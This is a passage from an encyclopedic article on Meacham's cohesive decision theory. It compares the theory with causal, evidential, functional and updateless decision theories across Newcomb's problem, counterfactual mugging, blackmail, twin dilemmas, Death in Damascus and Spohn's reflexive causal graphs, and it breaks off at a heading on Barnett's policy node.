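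Meacham prefers to read ic as the agent's ur-priors, the credences it ought to have with no evidence at all. This reverses the advice to the same woman. Without evidence she would not know what the boxes contained, and she would expect a one-boxing strategy to go with a full box, so the evidential version tells her to take one box. This reading requires an account of what the ur-priors are. Objective Bayesians hold that they are the same for everyone, while subjective Bayesians allow them to differ between agents. Also, no agent is ever without evidence, so what she "would have bound herself to" no longer describes a choice she could have made at any particular time. The causal version needs a time for that choice, because whether a commitment can affect a prediction depends on which comes first.

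The philosopher Dennis Whitcomb also suggested reading ic as something like the initial credences of an ideal subject in the agent's situation. Cohesive decision theory would then resemble "ideal observer" theories in ethics, which define what is right as what a perfectly placed judge would approve. This reading would require a description of the ideal subject, including how much it knows at the start. Meacham adds that the formula might use the ideal subject's initial utilities as well. An agent could then end up serving values it has never held, which is awkward for a theory that Meacham presents as one of prudence.

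Barnett observes that Meacham explains what initial credences are but says little about why an ideally rational agent should use them. Meacham does say that belief in the theory is justified to the extent that the theory gives the intuitively right advice, and he claims that it is more appealing than standard theory in several ways. The theory's unwelcome results are especially important because he offers no independent argument for the rule that could outweigh them.

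### When the agent does not know its initial credences

A second formula replaces the initial utilities with current ones and averages over the initial credences the agent might have had:

CoEU₂(CS) = Σᵢ cr(icᵢ) × [ Σ icᵢ(w : CS) × u(w) ]

Each icᵢ is a candidate for the agent's initial credences, and cr(icᵢ) is the agent's current credence that this candidate is the right one. The agent scores a strategy under each candidate and then averages the scores, weighting each by cr(icᵢ).

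Take a version of counterfactual mugging with an infallible predictor and a coin that may be weighted. The predictor asks for $100 on tails, and on heads it pays $150 to an agent who would have paid. The coin has landed tails. The agent no longer remembers whether she initially gave heads a probability of 50% or 20%, but she is 70% confident that it was 50%. Under the evidential version, a strategy of refusing is worth nothing on either candidate, and a strategy of paying has these scores:

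| Initial credence in heads | Agent's confidence that this was hers | Score for paying on tails |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.7 | 0.5 × $150 − 0.5 × $100 = $25 |
| 20% | 0.3 | 0.2 × $150 − 0.8 × $100 = −$50 |

The average is 0.7 × $25 − 0.3 × $50 = $2.50, so she pays. She would refuse if her confidence in the first candidate were below two-thirds. Seeing the coin land tails does not affect the calculation, because it gives her no evidence about what she used to believe.

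The change of utilities matters when people's values change. Meacham describes an agent who at first values only the happiness of sentient beings and later only money. Under his original formula, she must keep promoting happiness after she has stopped caring about it. Under the second, she collects money, even at other people's expense. This is more plausible as advice to the person she has become, but it gives up part of the original idea, since her younger self would have bound her to promoting happiness if she could. The second formula therefore coordinates an agent's choices only across changes of belief.

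Meacham also had a technical reason for offering the second formula. It depends only on the agent's current credences, current utilities and available acts, as do the rules covered by the Binding Principle. His test for whether a rule recommends itself also assumes that the rule has this form. He says both cohesive rules pass the test, but advises caution about this claim because the first rule does not have this form.

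### A strategy for every possible agent

Cohesive decision theory coordinates one agent's choices at different times. In the same footnote, Meacham sketches a way to coordinate the choices of different agents. A global comprehensive strategy (GCS) assigns a comprehensive strategy to every possible agent, and the agent scores it as follows:

GCoEU(GCS) = Σᵢ cr(oupᵢ) × [ Σ oupᵢ(w : GCS) × u(w) ]

Here oupᵢ is a candidate for the objective ur-prior, the single set of credences that everyone ought to have without evidence. Assuming that such a prior exists avoids having to decide whose priors to use. The agent finds the best global strategy and carries out its own part of it.

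For example, suppose two aid workers who cannot communicate must each either start on a bridge or dig a well. The bridge is worth 10 but needs both workers, while each well is worth 3 and needs only one. Both workers care only about the total value. If one of them thinks there is a 20% chance that the other will choose the bridge, choosing it herself has an expected value of 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 3 = 4.4, and digging a well has an expected value of 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 6 = 5.4, so a CDT agent digs. Under the best global strategy, both workers build the bridge, so under the global rule, she should start on it even though she expects the other worker to dig.

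The formula is also limited because it uses the deciding agent's own utilities. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, a twin who cares only about her own money gives the highest score to a global strategy on which she defects and the other cooperates, since this pays her $1,001,000 (assuming the twins are different enough for this to be possible). The other twin reasons in the same way, so both defect and get $1,000 each. Under the ordinary evidential version, both would have cooperated. The global rule is therefore most useful to agents who already want the same things.

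### The alcoholic at the bar

Meacham admits that the theory has counterintuitive consequences. One involves an alcoholic who enjoys the atmosphere of her local bar but believes that if she goes, she will give in to temptation and drink. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose she values an evening at the bar without alcohol at 10, an evening at home at 0, and an evening of drinking at −100, and thinks there is an 80% chance that she will drink if she goes.

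The expected utility of going to the bar is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × (−100) = −78, so under both CDT and EDT she should stay at home. A cohesive agent compares strategies instead. "Go and don't drink" scores 10, "stay at home" scores 0, and "go and drink" scores −100. The first score is the highest, so under cohesive decision theory she should go to the bar and, once there, not drink, even though she expects to drink anyway.

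This happens because CS is the proposition that she acts in accordance with the strategy at every decision, so the calculation excludes the possibility that she lapses. The same supposition rescues Eve by letting her treat "take a hundred pieces and then stop" as something she will carry out. The aid worker waiting alone at the bridge has a similar problem with other people's compliance. An agent does not need willpower to apply the theory, but the theory's advice can be disastrous for an agent who lacks the willpower to keep following it.

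A defender of the theory could say that abstaining is not really an option for the alcoholic. If she could not refuse a drink once she was in the bar, no strategy could prescribe refusing, and the best strategy would be to stay at home. This defense covers compulsion, but not someone who could refuse and probably won't. A defender could instead score a strategy by what would happen if the alcoholic adopted it, including any lapses. "Go and don't drink" would then score −78. But this formula differs from Meacham's, and it requires agents to predict how well they will follow each strategy.

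The other result he mentions affects only the evidential versions. In Gibbard and Harper's problem with transparent boxes, these versions require the agent to take only one box, whatever she sees. If the predictor is 99% reliable, a committed one-boxer will find that box empty about once in a hundred times. She is then required to take the empty box and leave the $1,000 she can see in the other.

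### Reception

Few philosophers have taken up cohesive decision theory, perhaps because Meacham presented it mainly as a counterexample. Wei Dai's updateless decision theory, which is very similar, has been discussed much more. A draft of Meacham's paper is dated 20 May 2009, the year in which Dai published his proposal, and the published paper's bibliography lists nothing by Dai. *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, a later discussion, says that Dai's theory in effect has an agent ask what it would have committed to in advance, without any observations. Meacham describes his own rule in almost the same way.

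Meacham's theory differs from Dai's mainly in that Meacham's agent conditions or images only on its own strategy, so his theory lacks the logical dependence that Dai's shares with FDT. The global rule includes other agents but gives each its own strategy, whereas an agent following Dai's theory treats its own choice and an exact copy's as one choice.

In AI safety research, Soares and Fallenstein noted early on, in a single sentence, that Meacham's procedure is similar to Dai's. The debate over whether to judge acts or policies has continued under the name of Dai's theory. The 2026 LessWrong essay *coherent care* argues against CDT and EDT as naive ways of acting on updated beliefs, but allows for some other forms of updating.

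The philosophers Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) use cohesive decision theory in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* in discussing an objection to EDT. David Lewis had objected that EDT recommends "managing the news", or choosing acts because they would be good signs rather than because they would do any good. Isaacs and Levinstein agree but think that Newcomb's problem illustrates the objection poorly, because other theories also recommend one-boxing, for different reasons. On their reading, a cohesive agent takes one box because at the beginning of its life, before anyone had made a prediction, it would have wanted to bind itself to doing so.

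They propose a different case against EDT. Captors have tossed a fair coin to decide whether to torture a prisoner, John, or release him unharmed. In each of two rounds, a light flashes red or green. The probability of red is 90% if they are going to torture him and 10% if they are not. Whenever John sees red, he can pay $1 to make any later flash red too. His captors then erase his memory of the round. He is certain that he makes the same choice every time he sees red. He now sees red. If he doesn't pay, he should be 90% confident that they will torture him. If he does pay, he might have rigged this flash earlier, so it is weaker evidence of torture and his confidence should be below 90%. Under EDT he should therefore pay, although paying does nothing to prevent the torture. Under CDT and FDT he should keep his money. The same is true under cohesive decision theory, even in its evidential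 version, because by his credences before any light flashed, the chance of torture is 50% whichever strategy he follows, and paying only costs him money.

But in Newcomb's problem, Isaacs and Levinstein's explanation depends on the words "before anyone had made a prediction", so it does not cover Meacham's own example, in which the forecast is made before the agent is born. In that example, the causal version recommends taking both boxes. The evidential version still recommends taking one, but only because following a one-boxing strategy is a sign that the box is full, which is the kind of reason Lewis objected to.

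## What the causal version recommends, case by case

On Isaacs and Levinstein's account, a cohesive agent takes one box because it would have wanted to bind itself to doing so. Meacham's formula scores a strategy by what would happen if the agent followed it, and has no term for binding. In most of the standard cases, the causal version's verdict depends on whether following a strategy is equivalent to having bound oneself to it.

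### Two ways to suppose a strategy

Imaging, which makes Meacham's formula causal, moves the probability of each world to the nearest world in which the agent acts in accordance with the strategy. If someone two-boxes, one nearby world in which they follow a one-boxing strategy is the same up to the moment of choice, when they take one box instead. In another, they have been a committed one-boxer since birth, and everything that commitment would have affected is different too, including the forecast made by anyone who had studied them.

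On the behaviour reading, supposing a strategy means supposing only that the agent's acts accord with it, so earlier predictions don't change. On the disposition reading, it means supposing that the agent has been disposed to follow the strategy since some earlier time, called the initial time. Only predictions made after the initial time then depend on the strategy. In a causal graph, the behaviour reading corresponds to intervening on the agent's acts, and the disposition reading to intervening on the policy node.

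Meacham uses neither term and doesn't discuss the choice between them. His formula suggests the behaviour reading, because CS is the proposition that the agent "will act in accordance with" a strategy, which is a claim about acts. A footnote on the theory's unwelcome results also suggests this reading. In it, Meacham says that the evidential versions take one box when both boxes are transparent, but he doesn't say this of the causal versions, which would often do the same on the disposition reading.

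His gloss on the formula suggests the disposition reading. He describes the recommended acts as those the agent would have committed herself to if she could, and committing early enough changes what a predictor finds. His definition of binding also suggests this reading. A binding act must lead to the outcome the agent would have reached by following the strategy without binding herself. So if committing to one box before the forecast brings the million, merely following a one-boxing strategy must bring it too, which is true only if supposing the strategy changes the forecast.

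Isaacs and Levinstein clearly mean the disposition reading. The LessWrong essay *Decision theory* gives an early version of the same idea using Pearl's graphs. It describes agents that evaluate their options by setting a node for their own "innards". They take one box because innards of that sort would have caused the predictor, Omega, to fill the box after scanning them.

Meacham doesn't apply the causal version to the standard cases. Unless credited to someone else, the verdicts and calculations below are inferences from his formula under each reading.

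### Newcomb's problem and the date of the prediction

On the behaviour reading, the causal version recommends taking both boxes. The forecast is the same whichever strategy the agent follows, so a two-boxing strategy is worth $1,000 more than a one-boxing strategy, as in CDT.

A strategy covers everything the agent does in its life, though, and some of this may influence the predictor. In a version of the problem that Barnett quotes, the predictor may base its forecast on a study of the agent's childhood or on the agent's responses to Rorschach tests. These responses are acts, so a strategy can prescribe them. The best strategy on the behaviour reading is then to answer as a one-boxer would until the predictor has left and take both boxes afterwards, but a predictor who sees through this will leave the box empty.

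On the disposition reading, the recommendation depends on when the predictor made the forecast. If the predictor made it after the initial time and is right 99% of the time, a one-boxing strategy is worth $990,000 and a two-boxing strategy $11,000. If the predictor made it before the initial time, two-boxing is again worth $1,000 more. FDT recommends one-boxing in both cases, as long as the predictor made the forecast by modelling how the agent decides.

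An agent may not know when the predictor made the forecast. Let e be the agent's initial credence that the forecast came after the initial time. One-boxing yields $979,000 more than two-boxing if the forecast came after that time and $1,000 less if it did not, so the agent should one-box whenever e is greater than 1,000/980,000, or about 0.1%. On this reading, the agent takes both boxes only when it is almost certain that the forecast predates its disposition.

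*Can you control the past?* (Carlsmith 2021) describes a case where the agent would be certain. The predictor is the agent's long-dead great-grandfather, whose predictions were right about 80% of the time and who left the boxes in the attic for the agent to open at eighteen. EDT still favours taking one box, with an expected $800,000 against $201,000 for taking both. Carlsmith thinks one-boxing is right in Newcomb's problem but is more drawn to two-boxing here. The causal version recommends taking both boxes on either reading.

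### Son-of-CDT

The disposition reading closely resembles the theory that a CDT agent would adopt if it could rewrite itself. Before a forecast, a CDT agent can see that becoming a one-boxer would cause the predictor to fill the box, so it has a causal reason to change. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that an agent rewriting itself at time t would make itself always do whatever was best according to the causal relations as they stood at t. The new agent would do well in every Newcomb-like problem that began after t and badly in every one that began earlier.

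Writers on these theories call the successor "Son-of-CDT". According to Arbital's *Son of CDT*, the successor takes one box if Omega examined the successor itself, and both if Omega examined the original CDT agent and worked out from it what the successor would do. Any further agents the successor builds keep the same cut-off, which is the moment when the original agent first wrote the successor's code.

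One reader of Carlsmith's essay suggested that two convinced causalists could discuss Newcomb's problem, commit themselves to one-boxing and so reach something like FDT without doubting CDT. Another commenter, dxu, replied that the causalists would still take both boxes if Omega had made its forecast before they talked, even if Omega had foreseen how the discussion would end. Vladimir Nesov added that a CDT agent in effect stops caring about anything outside its causal future. Rewriting itself keeps the agent from losing more of these concerns but doesn't restore those it has already lost.

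On the disposition reading, a cohesive agent behaves like a Son-of-CDT agent that rewrote itself at the initial time. If the initial time is birth, a cohesive agent can choose differently from a Son-of-CDT agent that rewrites itself later, when a forecast was made between birth and the rewriting. Suppose an agent is born in 1990, follows CDT until it rewrites itself in 2020, and then meets a predictor who made a forecast in 2005. The rewritten agent takes both boxes. An agent that applies the causal version of Meacham's rule in 2020 takes only one, because a disposition dating from 1990 would have affected the forecast.

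Soares and Fallenstein use a case they call retro blackmail to show how the cut-off can hurt an agent. It is the same as counterfactual blackmail, except that the researcher works from a copy of the agent's original source code, and the agent can rewrite itself after the researcher takes the copy but before the researcher decides whether to release the virus. A CDT agent treats the probability of blackmail, p, as fixed. With Barnett's smaller stakes of $150 in damage and a $100 payment, committing to refuse is worth −$150 × p and remaining an agent that pays is worth −$100 × p, so the agent declines to commit. With Soares and Fallenstein's stakes, a million times as large, an agent that thinks blackmail is certain would pay up to $49 million to avoid a modification that made it refuse. On the disposition reading, the causal version refuses to pay if the initial time came before the copying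 and pays if it came after. On the behaviour reading it pays, and an FDT agent refuses.

One argument for a decision theory is that a CDT agent would rewrite itself to follow it. Carlsmith points out that with strange enough rewards, it can be worth rewriting oneself into almost anything. If Omega paid millions to people who believed that Paris was in Ohio, acquiring the belief might be worth it, but the belief would still be false. He suggests restricting the argument to changes that pay off in a wide range of fair cases. A CDT agent's wish to become a one-boxer might well pass this test. But the agent wants to become one only for forecasts that have not yet been made, so the argument supports the disposition reading with its cut-off and does not support one-boxing in the attic.

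### Counterfactual mugging

Counterfactual mugging illustrates the difference between judging by the prior and treating the policy as a cause of the prediction. The agent is asked to pay $5 if a coin lands tails, and receives $1,000,000 if the coin lands heads and the predictor forecast that the agent would pay. The agent's initial credence in each outcome of the toss is one half.

On the behaviour reading, the prediction doesn't vary with the strategy. Let q be the initial probability that the predictor forecast payment. The two strategies are worth:

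Pay on tails: ½ × (−$5) + ½ × q × $1,000,000

Refuse on tails: ½ × $0 + ½ × q × $1,000,000

The terms for heads are identical, so they cancel whatever q is. Paying costs $2.50 in expectation, so the agent refuses, even though it has not updated on the coin.

If the predictor is infallible and makes the forecast after the initial time, then on the disposition reading q is 1 for an agent that would pay and 0 for one that would not. The strategy of paying is then worth ½ × (−$5) + ½ × $1,000,000 = $499,997.50, the figure Barnett gives, and refusing is worth $0.

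If an agent has conditioned on tails, the heads term disappears from both sums and paying simply loses $5. This is true even if the agent's policy did cause the prediction, because the prediction makes a difference only on heads. Barnett notes this too: if one fixes the coin at tails in the causal graph, intervening on the policy node gives the same verdict as CDT. There are four combinations, and paying is better in only one of them:

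| Value of paying compared with refusing | The policy does not cause the prediction | The policy causes the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Agent has updated on tails | −$5 | −$5 |
| Agent judges by the prior | −$2.50 | +$499,997.50 |

An agent that considers only causal effects will therefore pay only if its policy causally influences the prediction and it refuses to update on the coin's outcome. Whether an agent ought to refuse to update is a separate question. The causal influence can be extremely weak. If a disposition to pay raises the probability of a favourable forecast by d, it gains an average of $500,000 × d and costs an average of $2.50, so d only has to exceed five in a million.

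FDT agents pay because they don't condition on the coin and they treat the prediction as depending on what their procedure outputs for tails. This dependence doesn't have to be causal, so they pay even when the prediction was made before they existed. The causal version refuses to pay in that case on both readings.

Cohesive decision theory and Son-of-CDT also differ in the mugging. A CDT agent that rewrites itself after learning that the coin landed tails uses the beliefs it has then, so its successor refuses to pay. An agent following Meacham's rule uses its initial credences no matter when it starts to think about the problem.

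### Four shorter cases

The same method gives the following results for four more standard cases. The predictor in transparent Newcomb and the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker are right 99% of the time. The column for the disposition reading assumes they form their judgements after the initial time.

| Case | Behaviour reading | Disposition reading | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparent Newcomb, both boxes full | Leaving the $1,000 costs $1,000 × the probability that the box is full: take both | Leaving it is worth $990,010, taking it $11,000: take only the million | Takes only the million |
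| Parfit's hitchhiker, in the city | Paying costs $1,000 × the probability of rescue: refuse | Paying is worth −$10,990, refusing −$990,000: pay | Pays |
| Smoking lesion | Abstaining costs $1,000: smoke | Abstaining costs $1,000: smoke | Smokes |
| XOR blackmail | Paying costs $1,000 × the probability that the letter comes: refuse | Paying costs $1,000 × the probability that there are no termites: refuse | Refuses |

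In transparent Newcomb, the sum for leaving the $1,000 is 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000. The last term is included because the predictor considers only what the agent would do on seeing both boxes full, so an agent that finds the second box empty can still take the $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares reach the same totals for FDT.

In the version Meacham discusses, the predictor forecasts what the agent would do on seeing the box full and on seeing it empty, and leaves it empty for anyone who would take one box only on seeing the million. An agent that wants a good chance of a full box must therefore be willing to take just that box even when it is empty. On the disposition reading, the causal version accepts this whenever the forecast comes late enough, so it shares the awkward result that Meacham lists for the evidential versions.

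Yudkowsky and Soares call leaving the $1,000 in transparent Newcomb "precisely equivalent" to paying the driver. They suggest that people judge the cases differently because the money in the box is vivid in one and death in the desert in the other, or because cheating a rescuer seems immoral. On the disposition reading, the cases are equivalent only if the timing is the same. The driver must judge the agent's honesty face to face, during the agent's life, whereas the predictor could have filled the boxes a century earlier. If the initial time is the agent's birth, the causal version always recommends paying the driver but sometimes recommends taking both transparent boxes.

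The recommendation in the smoking lesion is the same on both readings because neither what the agent does nor what it is disposed to do affects the lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with two offers to a CDT agent. The agent would accept an offer to bind it to one-boxing before the predictor makes a forecast, since this makes the million much more likely. It would reject an offer to bind it to abstaining from smoking before the cancer spreads, because abstaining does nothing for its health. This is strong evidence that one can consistently take one box and smoke, which Gibbard and Harper had denied.

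The smoking lesion is a weak test case, though. The agent has to be unsure of its own desires, since otherwise it could infer from its fondness for smoking whether it had the lesion. And if everyone in the population followed EDT, nobody would smoke, so there would be no correlation between smoking and the lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares recommend that philosophers stop using the case.

XOR blackmail avoids these difficulties, and the stakes in Soares and Fallenstein's original version are easier to work with. The agent is a trading program that thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. In the letter, the researcher asks for $100 million. On the disposition reading, an agent that would pay receives the letter whenever there is no scandal, so its strategy is worth 0.996 × (−$100 million) + 0.004 × (−$150 million) = −$100.2 million. An agent that would refuse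 receives the letter only when there is a scandal, so its strategy is worth −$0.6 million. On this reading, the strategy affects when the letter comes but not whether there is a scandal. On the behaviour reading, the strategy affects neither, and paying just gives the researcher $100 million.

### Twins, copies and the global rule

The twin prisoner's dilemma may not involve a prediction made at a particular time. On the behaviour reading this makes no difference, because the twin's choice stays fixed and defecting is worth $1,000 more. On the disposition reading, the recommendation depends on how the twin came to resemble the agent.

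Soares and Fallenstein describe a case in which the twin is a copy. At time 1 the agent can rewrite itself, at time 2 someone copies it, at time 3 both agents can rewrite themselves, and at time 4 they play. Mutual cooperation is worth 2 to each and mutual defection 1. At time 1, a CDT agent would rewrite itself to cooperate, since the copy would inherit the change. If it doesn't, it has no causal reason to change at time 3, because a change to one agent no longer affects the other. On the disposition reading, if the initial time is before the copying, the causal version recommends cooperating at time 4 even if the agent never rewrote itself.

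That covers the original agent, but the copy's life may have begun only at time 2. If so, supposing that the copy had a different disposition changes nothing about the original. The original should then cooperate and the copy should defect, but two identical deterministic agents with the same inputs can't act differently. An agent that can't tell which it is could avoid this problem by weighing both possibilities. With the standard payoffs, cooperating gains $999,000 if it is the original and loses $1,000 if it is the copy. At even odds, the average gain is $499,000, so both cooperate. In his paper, Meacham doesn't say when a copy's life begins, so this is an addition to his theory.

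If the twins never had a common origin, or if their similarity dates from before the agent's initial time, the causal version defects on both readings. FDT cooperates in all these cases, because it requires only that the twins compute the same function. Carlsmith thinks that any theory which defects against an exact deterministic copy is wrong. He argues that an agent with such a copy can make it write anything on a distant whiteboard by writing the same thing on its own, so the only possible outcomes are that both cooperate or both defect. In the comments, Dweomite objected that if both programs are fixed, only one of those two outcomes is possible. This objection raises FDT's difficulty with reasoning from contradictions again, but it doesn't help the causal version, which still has to consider the twins choosing differently, an outcome the set-up rules out from the start.

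Meacham's global rule assigns a strategy to every possible agent. An agent that cares only about its own money gives the highest score to a global strategy on which it defects and the other agent cooperates, as the earlier example of two selfish twins showed. Meacham's definition doesn't exclude this strategy even for exact copies, because it counts two copies as two agents, each with its own strategy.

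The evidential version of the global rule can still exclude the lopsided strategy. If the agent is certain that the copies will act alike, that strategy has probability zero, and conditioning on it is undefined. Of the strategies that remain, mutual cooperation is best. In the causal version, imaging moves probability to a world in which the copies act differently, just as it does when CDT is used to evaluate defecting against a copy that cooperates. The lopsided strategy is then worth $1,001,000, so the causal global rule recommends that each copy defect, and each gets $1,000. It recommends cooperation only if the copies care about something in common. If both want to maximise the total, mutual cooperation is worth $2,000,000, compared with $1,001,000 when one defects and $2,000 when both do.

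The global rule has a similar difficulty in Newcomb's problem, since the predictor is presumably an agent too. In the global strategy that is best for a selfish player, the predictor fills the box regardless and the player takes both boxes, for $1,001,000, so the rule recommends taking both. Coordinating with every possible agent helps little when the calculation lets the player choose the other agents' strategies for the player's own benefit.

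### Does the causal version answer "why ain'cha rich?"

Meacham concludes that his cohesive rules escape the "why ain'cha rich?" argument, and he doesn't restrict this to the evidential versions. The claim is false for the causal version on the behaviour reading. The agent takes both boxes even if the predictor studied it yesterday, and it usually leaves with $1,000. A CDT agent that can bind itself does better, because it would have committed to taking one box before the predictor arrived. A theory meant to give the benefits of binding to agents that can't bind themselves should do at least as well.

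On the disposition reading, the causal version does much better. Its followers get the million whenever the forecast is made after the initial time. In the series of baseball bets, they back the Yankees throughout and can expect to finish $7 ahead. But Meacham's example of a forecast made before the agent's birth still counts against the causal version. He used the example to show that a CDT agent would end up poor even if it could bind itself. If this version prescribes what such an agent would have bound itself to do, its followers end up poor too.

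A defender could give the usual causalist reply that an early predictor rewards irrationality. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that some problems do reward irrationality. They imagine "alphabetical decision theory", which recommends whichever act comes first in the alphabet, and a predictor who rewards only people who follow it. Nobody should adopt the theory for that reason. But they deny that Newcomb's problem is like this, because its predictor responds only to what agents will do, however they reach their decisions, so anyone who predictably takes one box gets the million.

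This reply has more force against the causal version of cohesive decision theory than against ordinary CDT. A CDT agent gives the same reason for taking both boxes no matter when the forecast was made. On the disposition reading, a cohesive agent takes one box if the predictor made the forecast the day after the agent was born, and both if the predictor made it the day before, even though the method and rewards are the same. Someone who thinks that only causes matter can accept this, since the agent's disposition could have influenced one forecast and not the other. But they can no longer say that the predictor rewards irrationality in general, because on their own theory it is rational to take one box when the forecast comes after the agent's birth.

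### Death in Damascus

Meacham also says that his rules avoid the objection from unstable decisions. The standard example is Gibbard and Harper's Death in Damascus. Death's appointment book, written weeks ahead from very reliable predictions, lists where she will meet each person. A man knows he has an appointment tomorrow and must choose between Damascus and Aleppo. If he follows CDT, leaning towards either city makes the other look better.

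Gibbard and Harper thought the instability was a feature of the man's situation and not a fault in CDT. Meacham agrees that this simple case is only a small problem for CDT, because the man still ends up in one city or the other. Meacham worries more about Reed Richter's longer version, in which a man wanders the desert for hours. The causal version avoids the wandering on both readings because it compares whole walks.

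The causal version also avoids the reversals in the simple case, because the agent ranks its strategies by its initial credences, which don't change as it leans one way or the other. But on the behaviour reading, its recommendation isn't much better. Suppose survival is worth 1,000 to the man, he is already in Damascus, and his initial credence that Death will be there is 70%. Before counting the journey, going to Aleppo scores 700 and staying scores 300, so he should be willing to give up almost 400 to go. If Death is right 99% of the time, the journey gains him nothing, because she will nearly always be waiting in Aleppo if he goes.

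*New paper* (2017), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes this objection to CDT, whose followers would give up any amount of utility in "a pointless flight from Death". The paper it announces, Soares and Levinstein's *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2017; published in *The Journal of Philosophy* as Levinstein and Soares 2020), presents several new counterexamples to CDT and EDT. In one, CDT rules out the best act because another act is better in every state that the agent cannot affect. On the behaviour reading, the causal version of Meacham's theory is also open to MIRI's objection.

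The rule stops the man from changing his mind on the road, but it doesn't settle what he should believe at the outset, so some instability remains. If he knew from the start that he would follow the rule and that it would send him to Aleppo, he should have expected Death in Aleppo. But with those initial credences, the rule would have kept him in Damascus. If the journey costs nothing, the only initial credences consistent with knowing all this are even ones, on which the two cities tie.

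On the disposition reading, Death's entry in the book depends on the man's strategy if she wrote it after the initial time. Both cities then offer a 1% chance of survival, worth 10, so he stays in Damascus to avoid the cost of the journey. FDT also recommends staying, because an FDT agent expects Death to have foreseen whatever its procedure outputs. If she wrote the entry before the initial time, the disposition reading recommends the same pointless flight as the behaviour reading, while FDT still recommends staying.

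The readings also disagree about a way of improving his chances. *Dicing with death*, a blog post, discusses a case from Arif Ahmed's 2014 paper of the same title. The man can pay a small fee to let a coin choose the city, and Death cannot predict the coin. This would cut his chance of dying from nearly 1 to one half. But if he starts out thinking Death is equally likely to be in either city, then by CDT's calculation he already has an even chance of surviving wherever he goes, so paying for the coin seems to gain him nothing.

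On the behaviour reading, the causal version recommends against the coin for the same reason. Whatever his initial credences, at least one city seems to give him an even chance or better, so no fee is worth paying. On the disposition reading, with an entry made after the initial time, the coin is worth 500 minus the fee and each city at most 10, so he pays for the coin, as he would under FDT.

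## Making the policy a cause of the prediction, 2012 to 2018

On the disposition reading, the causal version of Meacham's theory recommends one-boxing whenever the agent's disposition came before the prediction. Meacham did not explain what sort of thing this disposition is or how it could have effects. Wolfgang Spohn, a philosopher at the University of Konstanz, and later Barnett tried to explain this. Each drew a causal graph with a variable that influences both the act and the prediction, hoping to justify one-boxing without giving up CDT's principle that only causes count.

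### Spohn's change of mind

Spohn developed a version of CDT in 1976 and was a convinced two-boxer for decades afterwards. In *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (2012), he says he had come to find the usual reply to "why ain'cha rich?", that the predictor rewards irrationality, self-pitying. He still accepts CDT but thinks causalists have been using the wrong graph for Newcomb's problem.

In the usual graph, the act and the prediction each have an arrow to the payoff, but no arrow connects them to each other. Spohn objects that this graph leaves out the agent's decision. He separates the act, such as picking up one box, from the "decision situation", the state of belief and desire that ends in an intention and causes the act. A graph that includes the decision situation is "reflexive", because the agent who uses it reflects on the causes of its own act.

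He introduces the idea with Kavka's toxin puzzle, in a version where a scientist offers $10,000 and checks the agent's intention at midnight with a "cerebroscope". An agent that puts off deciding until noon the next day gains nothing by drinking. But the scientist asked for a decision before midnight, and a decision made by then causes both the reading and the drinking:

```
decision ---> cerebroscope reading ---> reward
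decision ---> drinking --------------> illness
```

The agent should therefore decide to drink, since $10,000 is worth a few hours of sickness. Spohn uses "decide" in a strong sense that includes intending to keep to the decision and refusing to reconsider it. When noon comes, the agent drinks without further thought.

For Newcomb's problem, the philosopher Ellery Eells had already drawn a graph with a decision situation in it. Something unknown about the agent caused both the decision situation and the prediction. Eells argued that agents know their own decision situations, so the act tells them nothing more about the unknown cause, and they should take both boxes. Spohn's suggestion, which he calls "shamefully simple", is that the decision situation is itself the common cause:

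```
decision situation ---> prediction ---> opaque box ---> payoff
decision situation ---> act --------------------------> payoff
```

If this graph is right, deciding to take one box leads the predictor to fill it.

Spohn tests the idea on three stories about smoking. In the true story, smoking causes cancer, so one should not smoke. In the second, which is the smoking lesion case with a gene in place of the lesion, one may as well smoke. In the third, the desire to smoke causes cancer by a route other than smoking. Spohn says that a rational person in the third story would not have the desire and so would not smoke. He thinks Newcomb's problem is like the third story and that two-boxers treat it like the second.

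### Reducing the graph

CDT normally applies to graphs that contain only acts and other events, so Spohn has to show how to turn a reflexive graph into one of these. He uses two operations. "Reduction" deletes a variable and adds arrows to account for the correlations that variable produced. If the deleted variable was a common cause of two others, reduction adds an arrow from the earlier of the two to the later. "Truncation", which Spohn shares with Pearl, deletes every arrow that leads into the act, because a deliberating agent treats its act as uncaused.

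These operations would normally lead to two-boxing. The prediction comes before the act, so deleting the decision situation leaves an arrow from the prediction to the act, which truncation then removes. Spohn therefore changes the rule for deleting decision situations so that the new arrow always runs from the act to the situation's other effects, even backwards in time. Truncation then leaves the arrow from the act to the prediction in place, and one-boxing has the higher expected utility.

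Spohn, who does not believe in backwards causation, calls the new arrow a "shadow arrow". It shows only that the act and the prediction have a common cause that is no longer in the graph. In an earlier paper on game theory, he had interpreted the apparent dependence between two players' acts in the same way. He defends the change by arguing that timing makes no difference to the causal structure. If the predictor read the agent's decision an hour after the act instead of before it, the unmodified procedure would give an arrow from act to prediction, that arrow would remain, and the procedure would recommend one-boxing.

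He is right that this difference would be arbitrary, but a causalist can avoid it by reversing the two steps. If the causalist first cuts the arrow into the act and then deletes the decision situation, nothing connects the act to the prediction, so two-boxing wins whether the prediction came before or after the act. Applying Pearl's do(act) to the full graph gives the same result. A causalist can therefore accept Spohn's reflexive graph and still take both boxes. One-boxing follows only if the agent evaluates the decision and its effects, and CDT has traditionally evaluated the act.

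Spohn also requires agents to be certain which decision situation they are in, which seems to prevent them from asking what would follow from a different one. He answers that he removes this certainty, and everything it implies, when he constructs the reduced graph, and that this graph contains everything the agent needs to choose. He admits that nobody knows the right general rule for graphs with several decision situations, but Newcomb's problem has only one, so ordinary expected utility is enough.

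Spohn considers timing the weak part of his argument. In the usual story, the agent first hears about the boxes while standing in front of them, after the prediction has been made. Spohn suggests that a rational agent was committed to one-boxing all along and discovers this by deliberating. He compares this to the belief that there are no polar bears in Africa, which a person may hold for years without having considered the question.

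This describes a lifelong one-boxer well enough, but it is less convincing for someone who changes their mind, as Spohn did. A predictor who examined him in 1980 would have found a committed two-boxer. An exceptionally good predictor might have foreseen his conversion to one-boxing, but the forecast would then have been based on whatever later changed his mind, not on a commitment he already had. Eells's graph represents this case, and Spohn agrees that two-boxing is rational there.

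### Barnett's policy node

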